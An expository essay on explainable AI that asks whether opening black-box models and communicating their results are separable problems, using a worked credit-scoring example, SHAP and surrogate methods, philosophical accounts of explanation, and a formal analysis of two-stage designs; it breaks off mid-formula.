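# Whether opening AI black boxes and making their results comprehensible are separable problems

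## The two problems and three meanings of "separable"

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a computer model produced a given output. It is needed because many models learn from data, and nobody writes down how they work. A bank can train a model on past loans, find that it predicts defaults well, and still not know why the model rejected a particular applicant. Researchers call a model a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

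*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. The first requirement suggests work on opening the model, which means building a model whose workings people can follow or extracting the workings of one that wasn't built that way. The second suggests work on communicating the result, which means putting what experts know about a model or its output into a form that a given person can understand and use. DARPA, the US defence research agency, asked for both when it set up its XAI programme. If these are two problems, statisticians can work on the first and psychologists or designers on the second. If they are one problem, dividing the work this way may produce open models that nobody can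 understand and clear explanations that aren't true of any model.

### A loan refused by a short rule

Take a homeowner who applies for credit secured on the house, and whom the bank refuses. Suppose the bank uses a scoring rule that Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, learned from real data released by the credit-scoring company FICO. The data cover about 10,000 home-equity applications with 23 features each, according to Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, and the outcome to predict is whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind at any point in two years. Put into ordinary words, the whole rule is this:

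| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Most recent credit inquiry less than a month old, or no value recorded | +2 |
| No value recorded for the most recent inquiry | −4 |
| Balances on cards and other revolving credit at 37% of the limit or less | −2 |
| External risk estimate of 78 or less | +2 |
| External risk estimate of 70 or less | +2 more |
| Average age of accounts 60 months or less | +2 |
| 85% or fewer of accounts free of late payments | +2 |

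More points mean more risk. A total of 2 corresponds to a 41.4% chance of default and a total of 4 to 58.6%. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 50%. The applicant has an inquiry from this month, an external estimate of 74, balances at 60% of the limit, old accounts and a clean payment record. These add up to 4 points, so the bank refuses the applicant.

This model is interpretable because its own structure can serve as an explanation of how it decides. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the kinds that researchers generally recognise as interpretable. Opening this model requires no special technique, only the bank's willingness to publish it. Until the bank does, even a very short rule is a black box to the applicant.

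Explaining the rule to people takes further work, because they need different things from it. In the original, the first condition reads "MSinceMostRecentInqexcl7days ≤ 0", which would help few applicants. An applicant mainly wants to know which lines counted and what to do about them. The bank's auditor, checking for unlawful discrimination, needs the full rule and the data to see whether a harmless-looking line stands in for a protected trait. An engineer would notice that a missing inquiry date triggers two lines at once, so a gap in the record lowers the score by 2 points. The engineer would also notice that the external risk estimate is itself a ready-made score, so this open model has an input whose calculation it doesn't show. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) call these three people the decision-subject, the examiner and the creator, and argue that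 one should ask to whom a system is interpretable, not whether it is.

Interpretable models can be long. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, start from a loan-default model consisting of a single equation that multiplies 42 features, each raised to its own fitted power. The equation is fully visible but cumbersome to inspect. They had to discard information to reduce it to a rule over seven features.

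### Working out the reasons

A refusal letter normally gives a few reasons, not a rule. One way to choose them is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For a linear score the calculation is simple. The contribution of feature *j* is

contribution = *w*ⱼ × (*x*ⱼ − average of *x*ⱼ),

the weight times the difference between this applicant and the average applicant. Each line of the bank's rule is a yes-or-no feature with its points as the weight, so the sum reduces to the applicant's points minus the average applicant's points. With invented but plausible averages:

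| Characteristic | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving balances | 0 | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| Recent inquiries | 2 | 0.8 | +1.2 |
| External risk estimate | 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Late payments | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Age of accounts | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Total | 4 | 2.6 | +1.4 |

The leading reason, balances, is a line on which the applicant scored zero, because most people earn a deduction for low balances and this applicant did not. The ranking also depends on the comparison group. Suppose that applicants who only just passed average −0.6 on balances and 0.3 on inquiries. The applicant's contributions relative to theirs are +0.6 for balances and +1.7 for inquiries, so inquiries become the leading reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the leading factor in real credit models also changes with the credit profiles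 chosen for comparison. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's interpretation of the US regulation on refusal notices, allows comparison with either all applicants or those at or just above the passing score. The letter must accurately describe the factors scored, but it need not explain how or why they counted.

### The same refusal from a neural network

Now suppose the bank replaces the rule with a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. Lenders have a reason to adopt more complex models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a benchmark of 41 classifiers in which models built by combining many simpler ones gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks defaulters above those who repay. But lenders using those models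 no longer had a table of coefficients to give a regulator.

Even a small network, with the 23 FICO features as inputs and two layers of 64 units, has 5,761 adjustable numbers. The engineer can print all of them, but that does not open the model in any useful sense, because the numbers interact and no single one corresponds to "recent inquiries". *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) points out that developers choose the architecture and the learning procedure but not the values that training produces, so they do not fully determine how the system solves its task.

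The bank can avoid the trouble by using an interpretable model from the start, or it can try to explain the network afterwards. An explanation that a separate method produces for a finished model is called post hoc. One kind is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the black box. The bank would feed the network thousands of applications, record its decisions, and train a small decision tree to reproduce them. If the tree agrees with the network on 930 of 1,000 new applications, its fidelity is 93%. Fidelity is different from accuracy in predicting who will default. Lumadjeng and colleagues found that fidelity could fall faster than predictive performance as they simplified their equation, so a short rule may still predict defaults well when it no longer reproduces the model it came from.

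According to *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), surrogates of the whole model are often inaccurate or oversimplified, or else too complex to read. The popular method LIME approximates the network only for cases close to one application. It creates slightly altered copies of the application, collects the network's decisions on them, and fits a simple model to the results, so it gives no picture of the network as a whole. SHAP, the other common method, extends the attribution above to models without fixed weights. It switches features from a reference profile to the applicant's values, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature's switch makes. In practice, programs approximate this average. Another kind of post hoc explanation describes what would have had to differ for the bank to approve the loan. *Against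 Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the case of a 55-year-old who learns that an applicant of 50 or younger would have got the loan. The statement may be accurate, but the applicant can't change their age, whereas they could, for example, cancel a credit card.

The three people therefore need different information extracted from the network, as well as different explanations. The applicant needs the few factors behind one decision. The auditor needs to know whether the network has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk (Zednik's example), and one applicant's attribution is not enough to establish that. An engineer who wants to correct such a fault needs to find the internal variables that encode that association.

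### Faithful, plausible, understood

Suppose the bank with the seven-line rule writes to the applicant that "your income is too low", but the rule has no line for income. The explanation is plausible, meaning that most people would find it convincing, but it is not faithful, because it doesn't accurately describe what the model computes.

Faithfulness is harder to define than this case suggests. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) imagine a model in which a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries 2.5, each independently. A SHAP-style method averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be switched. Card use contributes nothing in the half of the orders where it comes before credit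 history and 4 in the other half, so it is credited with 2, as is credit history. A letter with room for two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter, and if that figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. The method correctly divides responsibility for the score, but an applicant looking for mistakes wants to know which single correction would help most. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring faithfulness alone doesn't settle such choices, which must depend partly on the explanation's purpose.

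Comprehension is what people can correctly predict, answer or do after seeing an explanation, as distinct from how well they say they understand it. In the homeowner's case, we could test it by asking what single change would have got the loan. More than one answer is right. Bringing balances down to 37% of the limit would lower the score to 2, and so would waiting until the last inquiry was a month old or raising the external risk estimate from 74 to 79. Someone with only the attribution table could not work this out, because the table measures distance from the average applicant, not from the cut-off. Plain wording does not guarantee comprehension either. Chen and colleagues describe a person whose credit agency praises low card use but also warns that fewer than five open accounts looks risky. Each message is easy to read, but together they leave it unclear whether the person should open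 more accounts and use more credit.

### Two things that "results" can mean

The phrase "making results comprehensible" is ambiguous because a result can be either the model's output, such as the refusal or the figure of 58.6%, or the explanation of that output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that post hoc explanation involves two systems, the model and the algorithm that generates explanations of its behaviour, and each produces something that must be conveyed to people.

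To convey the output, a bank might tell a loan officer that 58.6% means about 59 in every 100 similar borrowers fall seriously behind. Zednik's loan officer, who receives only the number 0.794 and has to know that it signals high risk, needs this kind of help, and the bank can give it without opening the black box. Conveying an explanation requires having one, which raises the questions of where it came from and whether it is faithful. The dispute over separability is mostly about explanations, so an experiment on how best to display a probability is only indirectly relevant.

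### Separable in concept, in design and in practice

People who call the two problems separable may be making any of three claims.

*Separable in concept* means that either problem can be solved without solving the other. Examples in both directions would support this claim: a fully open model that its intended readers still cannot follow, and a result that people understand correctly although the model stays closed. An argument that solving one already involves solving the other would count against it. Whether the claim holds depends heavily on definitions. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself, so an open model that nobody understands is a contradiction in terms. Zednik treats opacity as a particular person's lack of knowledge, which would make opening the model for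 the applicant very close to informing the applicant. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), among others, put openness and comprehensibility in different categories.

*Separable in design* means that the problems can be solved one after the other without loss compared with solving them together. Write *V*(*m*, *e*) for how well people end up served by model *m* and presentation *e*, counting both the accuracy of the model and what they can do with the explanation. Working in sequence, the bank settles on a model *m*\* by technical criteria and then looks for the best way to present it. Working jointly, it searches over pairs. The loss is

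max over *m* and *e* of *V*(*m*, *e*) − max over *e* of *V*(*m*\*, *e*),

which can never be negative, since the joint search includes every pair that the sequence could reach. The claim is that the loss is zero, or too small to matter. A proof that it vanishes under realistic conditions would support the claim, as would an experiment in which a two-step procedure, such as the one Dhurandhar and colleagues have proposed, matched a joint one. It would count against the claim if early technical choices regularly ruled out good explanations. There is room for that to happen. Liu and colleagues' method produces whole pools of scoring rules with almost equal accuracy and different lines; two of their rules for breast lesions have AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on test data. A team that picks between such rules by the third decimal place may discard the one that patients could have used.

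*Separable in practice* means that dividing the work between methods or teams yields better explainable systems. No theorem can establish this. The evidence has to come from comparing divided and undivided efforts of similar size and skill on whether their explanations were faithful, whether the intended audience understood them, and whether anyone kept using them. Repeated success by specialists who pass their work on to others would support the claim. Methods that satisfied their developers but failed with applicants or auditors would count against it, provided the division caused the failure, not a shortage of money or time.

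One of these claims can be true when another is false. Two problems may be distinct in concept and still interact so strongly that solving them in sequence produces a worse design, as with the engine and the wings of an aircraft. Even then, dividing the work may be better in practice, because specialists may gain more from concentrating on one task than is lost by working in sequence. And a sequence that loses nothing in theory can fail in a bank where the people who write the letters never speak to those who build the model.

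## Conceptual arguments for and against the separation

One argument for the separation is that openness and comprehensibility are different properties. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) sorts systems by what a user can get from them. An opaque system gives an answer but no insight into its mechanism. An interpretable system lets the user see, study and understand the mathematics that turns inputs into outputs, as with the weights of a regression. A comprehensible system gives symbols alongside its answer, usually words or pictures, that let the user work out how the answer relates to the input. Such a system can still be opaque. For example, a program might label a photograph "factory" and list the machines it found there, so the user can reason about the label even if nobody can follow the calculation.

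Doran and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who to most patients is a black box that turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis. The doctor tells the patient about a few high-level indicators from the tests without explaining how the tests work, but can take a colleague through the technical steps from results to diagnosis. Doran and colleagues conclude that which kind of system is better depends on the user's background and purpose, and that research on both kinds should continue.

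The example of the doctor shows that one person can understand a result when somebody else has opened the box. That is enough for a division of labour, but it doesn't show that people can do without opening the model altogether. The patient can rely on the indicators without following the reasoning because the doctor followed it and picked out the indicators that mattered. With a neural network, there may be nobody in the doctor's position. The definition of a comprehensible system also doesn't require the symbols to have anything to do with how the system reached its answer. The photograph program could meet that definition even if it recognised the factory by a watermark.

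Doran and colleagues think that neither kind of system is enough. Two analysts with different background knowledge may draw different explanations from the same symbols, so they call for "truly explainable" systems that do the reasoning for the user. A reasoning engine would combine the symbols the model outputs with a knowledge base about the subject and deduce why the answer fits. But such a deduction can be valid without describing how the model reached its answer. They also point to research on extracting symbolic rules from networks, which would tie the deduction to the model but would require opening it.

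### Four combinations

If openness and comprehensibility are different properties, there should be systems with either one and not the other.

| | Easy to understand | Hard to understand |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | A list of three if-then rules that predicts from age and criminal record whether someone will be arrested again | The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with the AI model Claude in 2026 |
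| **Closed** | Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad" tool, which offers users reasons for an ad while the system that chose it stays out of sight | COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, with a secret formula and more than 130 inputs |

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), the source of the rule list and COMPAS examples, reports that the two models predict rearrest equally well. Alone, these examples would suggest that openness and comprehensibility are a single property, since the open model is clear and the closed one is obscure. The argument for separation depends on the other two combinations, open but obscure and closed but clear.

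*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) gives the Facebook tool as an example of a business using explanations to win trust. A user who reads that an advertiser wanted to reach people of a certain age can understand the explanation but can't check whether age mattered much. ProPublica's claim that COMPAS depended on race was also easy to understand, but outsiders couldn't settle whether it was true while the formula was secret. The news organisation had fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

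Some statements about a closed model are both clear and checkable, though. A loan applicant who resubmits the form with lower card balances and gets the loan has learned, without seeing inside the model, that the change affected its decision. Such statements describe which inputs lead to which outputs. To check a claim about why the model treats inputs that way, someone needs to have had better access to it.

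### A proof that people can inspect but not yet understand

The Riemann hypothesis is a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released his proof on 20 November 2026 as code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. A day later, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and that several checking programs, written independently in different languages, had accepted it. The proof could hardly be more open, since anyone can download the 175,187 files and examine any line.

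The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came without a readable paper. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge put the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages, after first saying as a joke that it ran to more than 250,000. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is writing a guide to the argument that people can study, with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that his own four checks of the Lean code finished without an error on 21 November, and that the guide had reached 265 pages the next day. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems, but it only reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses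 in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. Lean had therefore checked the whole proof while the human-readable account was still incomplete. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

This proof shows that complete access to every step of an argument need not bring understanding, even to experts who badly want it. However, a proof isn't a learned model, and publishing this one did nothing to open Claude. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, makes a related point about OpenAI's mathematical results in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the results himself.

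One anecdote offers slight evidence that the two problems are separable in design. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, quotes a remark that most of the papers OpenAI released in October were hard to read even for experts. One reader asked Claude for a better-written version of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, and got one. Claude had improved the presentation afterwards without redoing the mathematics. The anecdote doesn't show whether anybody understood the proof better as a result.

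A rewritten proof also needs its own check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, studied translation from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean and found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the breakdown of the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the company's written proof. Checking the Lean version therefore doesn't show whether the written argument is sound. They also proved that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, which a faithful translation has to do, is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do. This result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a good translation of any particular one. But whoever communicates a result still has to check that their account matches the opened version.

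### Explaining something that nobody understands

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the philosophical version of this argument, starting from the standard philosophical accounts of scientific explanation. On the oldest account, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and observations. If an event *x* follows from a law *L* and observations *E*, it also follows from *E* and a hundred more detailed laws that jointly imply *L*. The second deduction is longer and harder to follow, but by the same standard it is still an explanation. The paper gives parallel arguments for statistical, causal and mechanistic explanation, and concludes that added complexity can make an explanation worse or harder to understand without stopping it from being an explanation.

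Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a neural network of 18 layers that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. An explanation of one grading lists every weight and connection, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. The grading follows from these. Hardly anyone could make sense of the list, so they turn to interpretation, which they define as something one does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. For example, one might replace a variable *v* with "radiologically white tissue", or restrict the explanation to a single patient. If a deduction is too long to hold in mind, as with the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, one can look for a shorter route from the same premises to the same conclusion. Rubinstein's guide is an attempt at this.

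This separates the two problems cleanly in concept, but if a list of weights already counts as an explanation, anyone who can print the weights has solved the first problem, and nearly all the difficult work falls under interpretation. The engineer at the bank needs to know what the network's internal variables stand for, which is more than the raw numbers and less than an explanation fit for an applicant. The distinction Erasmus and colleagues draw is real, but it differs from the one between opening models and communicating their results.

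They also hold that people can explain things they don't understand but can't understand things they can't explain, so the separation runs in only one direction. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, disagrees. He thinks that true explanations of black boxes are mostly out of reach, and that people can understand a model through simplifications that are not strictly true of it, as scientists do with idealised models. But he also argues that people need an approximate model of the whole system before they can understand its individual decisions. On both accounts, people need some idea of how a system works to understand its decisions.

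### Dividing the steps and dividing the audiences

Calderon and Reichart draw a more practical distinction, between interpretability methods and explanations. They define an interpretability method as any approach that extracts insights into a mechanism of a language-processing system. An explanation also communicates those insights to the people concerned in terms they can understand. Computing SHAP values, the attribution scores from the credit example, is extraction. Plotting the scores and telling people how to read the plot turns them into an explanation. Calderon and Reichart say that most research on language models is about extraction.

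The steps are different, but Calderon and Reichart don't think one can complete the first before considering the second. In their scheme, what to extract and how to present it both depend on who needs the explanation. A physician wants the reasons behind the prediction for one patient, whereas a scientist wants the general pattern. If the technical team has computed only the general pattern, a better plot won't give the physician the reasons she needs. The steps are still separable in concept but not in design, at least if the first team works without knowing the audience.

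Calderon and Reichart also used a language model to classify about 2,000 papers on interpreting language-processing systems. Researchers in other fields rarely used explanations of internal components and tended to choose SHAP and LIME, which Calderon and Reichart attribute to the convenient software. Specialists in extraction may be producing explanations that outsiders can't use, or outsiders may have other questions, but the counts don't show which.

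In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) argue more boldly that researchers can, in practice, pursue what they call RED questions independently of BLUE ones. The RED culture of research serves developers and scientists who want to explore and debug models, and its explanations can be as complicated as necessary if they are faithful to the model and the data. The BLUE culture serves customers and patients and aims for explanations that are simple and easy to understand. Biecek and Samek complain that reviewers who demand tests on a wide range of users make it hard to publish methods meant only for experts.

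Biecek and Samek are surely right that a debugging tool for engineers doesn't need a trial with bank customers. But they divide the work by audience, and serving either audience involves both opening the model and making the results comprehensible. Engineers also have to understand what a tool shows them, and Biecek and Samek say that as few as ten parameters make a model difficult to analyse. An explanation for patients also has to be true of the model. Their argument supports having different specialists for different users, which is a kind of separability in practice, but it doesn't support giving one team the model and another the wording. They also don't compare the results of divided and undivided research.

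### Open to whom?

The main argument against separation is that calling a system "open" is incomplete without saying to whom. Zednik follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in treating opacity as a particular person's lack of knowledge, so on this view removing opacity always means informing somebody. For Humphreys, the missing knowledge concerns the elements of the system that are relevant to explaining what it does. Those elements vary with the person's job. A bank teller who operates a loan system has to know what type of information goes into each field and which output to pass on, while the engineer who maintains it has to know about the variables between input and output.

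Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, make comprehension a condition of explainability in their formal definition. They define explaining a model as representing it in some language for a particular audience and purpose. The model is explainable if there is such a representation that is accurate, that the audience can understand, and that achieves the purpose.

They illustrate the difference this makes with a regression on 10,000 features. Each coefficient is easy to explain, because each unit of feature *i* adds βᵢ to the output, and 10,000 such statements explain every part of the model. But the only general explanation of how the parts combine is that they add up, which doesn't help anyone see which features matter or why the model makes a particular prediction. If the features fall into meaningful groups, such as demographics and laboratory values, one can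 explain the groups and then how they combine. If they don't, most audiences still lack an explanation of the model as a whole, even though every part of it is transparent.

Merry and colleagues contrast this with PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 predictors and three interaction terms. They explain each predictor (for instance, each year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%), gather the predictors into four clinical groups, and explain how the groups combine. They wrote this explanation for academics who know predictive models, and they treat those readers' acceptance of it as evidence that it works. They did not test it with doctors or patients, so by their own definition they have explained PREDICT only to the academics.

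Definitions like these support the argument that the first problem contains the second. If a model is open only when people can follow its workings, and following them means understanding them, then nobody can open a model without making it comprehensible to someone. The argument applies even to Doran and colleagues, because they describe interpretable systems as ones that a user can "understand". Their contrast between interpretable and comprehensible systems is partly a contrast between two ways of being understood.

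The weak point in the argument is the word "someone". An engineer may understand a model while the applicant understands nothing about it, and all the work of informing the applicant then remains. The definitions show that opening a model includes communicating it to one audience, usually an expert one. Merry and colleagues use this point themselves. They split every explanation into a hypothesis about what a part of the model does and the evidence for it, and compare this with telling a patient that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate. The patient can understand the claim without reading the clinical trials, and a pharmacologist can check the trials.

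Other relational accounts also keep the distinction, under different names. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) argues for pragmatic theories of explanation, which require an explanation to be a good answer for a particular audience, over theories that require only correctness. But pragmatic theorists say that a correct explanation isn't necessarily a good one, which assumes that correctness is separate from goodness. Besold, one of Doran's co-authors, now holds with Uckelman, in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), that something is an explanation only if it is relevant to the question, lets the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true. "The algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason why the bank refused a loan, but it doesn't explain the refusal to the applicant. They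 add that reasons and causes, unlike explanations, need no audience. Finding the reasons is therefore still a separate task from turning them into an explanation for a given person.

Relational accounts are a bigger problem for separability in design. If the elements worth extracting depend on the person, a team that extracts them before consulting that person may extract the wrong ones. Researchers have nonetheless proposed separable designs for decades. Besold and Uckelman describe a 1995 scheme with a deep layer optimised for the task, a shallow layer optimised for comprehensibility, and a function that translates between them. Whether the translation loses anything important depends on what the deep layer contains, which can't be settled by definition. Besold and Uckelman conclude that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for somebody else, since each person's state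 of knowledge is private. This conclusion is too strong, because one can give people an explanation and see whether they then act in a better-informed way, which is Besold and Uckelman's own criterion.

### Building comprehension into the model

Rudin calls a model interpretable when its designer has constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what is known about the domain. A credit model might have to be short, for example, or its risk score might have to rise with every late payment. Good constraints vary by domain, so she thinks there can't be a single definition of interpretability. On this view, before training a model, the designer has to think about who will need to understand it.

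Her first objection to the alternative, a black box with a separate explanation, is that such explanations must be wrong. A completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell in which cases. Even perfect agreement on outputs would not be enough, because the explanation might reach them through different features, as ProPublica's model may have done with race.

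Rudin's argument is a good one against surrogates for a whole model, which is what she means by an explanation, but it doesn't work against explanations in general. Erasmus and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of any number. For positive inputs, "the output equals the input" is exactly right and simpler than the full rule. It doesn't replace the network, because it leaves out negative numbers. A statement about part of a model's behaviour can therefore be simple, useful and true, so Rudin's argument doesn't show that the two problems are conceptually inseparable.

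Her work on New York City's electrical grid is more directly relevant to design. The project aimed to predict failures from messy records, including accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The significant gains came when the team could interpret the results, find mistakes in the data and in their assumptions, and process the data again. A bank that finished its model before trying to explain it would miss such gains. This is one participant's recollection of one project, and no second team tried building the model first and explaining it afterwards for comparison, but it does show one way that leaving explanation until the end can hurt performance.

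Merry and colleagues give another reason to consider a network's structure before training. A small dense network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, so there are 2³³⁶ possible subsets of connections, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹. Any of these might be a part with a describable function, and because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, there is no way to tell from the layout where to look. A sparse network has natural boundaries. The difficulty is smaller than the number of subsets suggests, because nobody has to search them one by one, but choosing a sparse structure before training still makes the network easier to explain later.

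A constraint that makes a model readable to its designer may do little to help anyone else understand it. The seven-line credit rule satisfies Rudin's requirement of a short, constrained form, but its variable names would mean little to an applicant. Someone can translate the names after training without changing the model. But if the applicant needs a rule with different lines, translation isn't enough, because the model itself would have to change.

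## Formal analysis: when two steps do as well as one

Whether someone can translate a finished model without losing anything is partly a mathematical question about separability in design. In *Explaining the Explainable AI* (2020), Amit Dhurandhar of IBM conjectured that researchers can split explanation into two stages. Stage 1 uncovers what is happening in the model, and stage 2 conveys it in a form the user can understand. Dhurandhar complains that most methods try to do both at once, as Guidotti and colleagues' definition of explanation would require. For example, a method may look for a few features that reproduce the model's decision, using the small number as a proxy for what the user can handle.

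He thinks stage 1 is fairly easy to formalise, since one can check how well a simpler model reproduces the black box's outputs on new cases. Stage 2 has no such test, because nobody has an objective description of the user's mind. He suggests defining standard situations in which people need explanations and finding out which existing metrics matter most in each.

Dhurandhar applies the same division to causal explanations. In his view, engineers who recovered a system's complete causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, would have solved stage 1 in its most general form. Stage 2 would remain, since the graph might be too large to understand and its variables might be meaningless to people. Only a small graph with understandable variables would make stage 2 unnecessary.

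### A detour through a third model

If stage 1 doesn't have to produce anything readable, it can use models that users never see. Dhurandhar proposes a chain of models, possibly of decreasing complexity, in which only the last has to be simple. In his example, the black box is a fifth-degree polynomial with random noise added to the first 20% of its predictions. He first fits a straight line directly, using a robust method that gives little weight to points far from the line. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the line and the black box, is 2.29. He then fits a cubic to the noisy predictions and a line to the cubic. This second line is as simple as the first but has less than half the error.

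This is surprising, because the cubic is only an approximation to the black box. Dhurandhar's explanation is that the robust method minimises one kind of error, while he judges the result by another. If every step uses least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, and the same data points, the detour achieves nothing. Whatever the best cubic misses is then orthogonal to every cubic, and straight lines are a special case of cubics, so the missing part has no effect on the best line. In symbols,

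*P*(line) *P*(cubic) *f* = *P*(line) *f*,

where *P* stands for taking the least-squares fit. The same holds for any chain of linear families in which each family contains the next.

The effect of changing the kind of error is easy to see in a small case. Let the black box be *f*(*x*) = *x*³, observed at five points:

| *x* | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, *x*³ | −8 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
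| Least-squares line, 3.4*x* | −6.8 | −3.4 | 0 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Least-absolute-error line, 4*x* | −8 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The least-squares line misses the outer points by 1.2 and the points at −1 and 1 by 2.4, so its total squared error is 2 × 1.44 + 2 × 5.76 = 14.4. Minimising the sum of absolute errors gives a line with slope 4, which passes through the outer points but misses the points at −1 and 1 by 3 each, for a total squared error of 18.

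The two-step method fits a quadratic by least squares, then fits a least-absolute-error line to the quadratic. Because the data are symmetric about the origin, the quadratic's constant and squared terms are zero, leaving 3.4*x*. The second step then fits a line to points that already lie on one, so it also returns 3.4*x*. This reduces the squared error from 18 to 14.4, but only because one of the steps used least squares. Fitting the line directly by least squares would have done the same. If absolute error were what mattered, the two-step method would be worse, because it raises the total from 6 to 7.2.

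Fitting an intermediate model first cannot give a better result than a procedure that directly minimises the relevant error, over all the allowed simple models and on the relevant cases. It can help when the direct procedure doesn't achieve this. The software for fitting the simple model may minimise something else, or the data may be so noisy that an intermediate model usefully smooths them. Dhurandhar's example has both features, and he doesn't compare his result with a direct least-squares line, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

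The chain also depends on somebody having decided that the last model would be a straight line, presumably because the user can read one. If users' needs can be written down in advance, for example as a limit on the number of rules and a list of permitted features, the stage 1 team can then work alone. Otherwise, the team may optimise the wrong thing.

### Choosing the most faithful account first

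Suppose the bank has two explanations of its neural network. It measures how faithful each one is by how often someone who applied it correctly would reach the same decision as the network. The figures are invented.

| | Faithful | Loan officers apply it correctly | Loan officers predict the network correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 98% | 55% | about 54% |
| Account B | 95% | 90% | about 86% |

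A team that chooses the most faithful account before thinking about its readers picks A. If it considered both columns, it would pick B, and its loan officers would correctly predict the network's output in about 32 more cases out of every 100.

The last column is the product of the other two, which assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, so loan officers are as likely to slip when the account is right as when it is wrong. It also counts every slip as a wrong answer. With a yes-or-no decision, a slip in applying a wrong account could give the right answer by accident, but under independence this adds less than one percentage point to either figure. B ranks above A even without independence, because both steps go right in 53–55% of cases with A and 85–90% with B, regardless of how the two kinds of error overlap.

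Working in sequence would lose nothing if the accounts were equally easy to apply, or if better presentation could make A as easy as B. It would also lose nothing if the first team handed over both accounts and let the second team choose. That is easy with two accounts, but with thousands the first team would need to know something about the readers to decide which ones to keep.

### What the second stage cannot add

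Let *M* be the model, *F* the findings of stage 1 and *P* a presentation made from those findings alone. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that

*I*(*M*; *P*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *F*),

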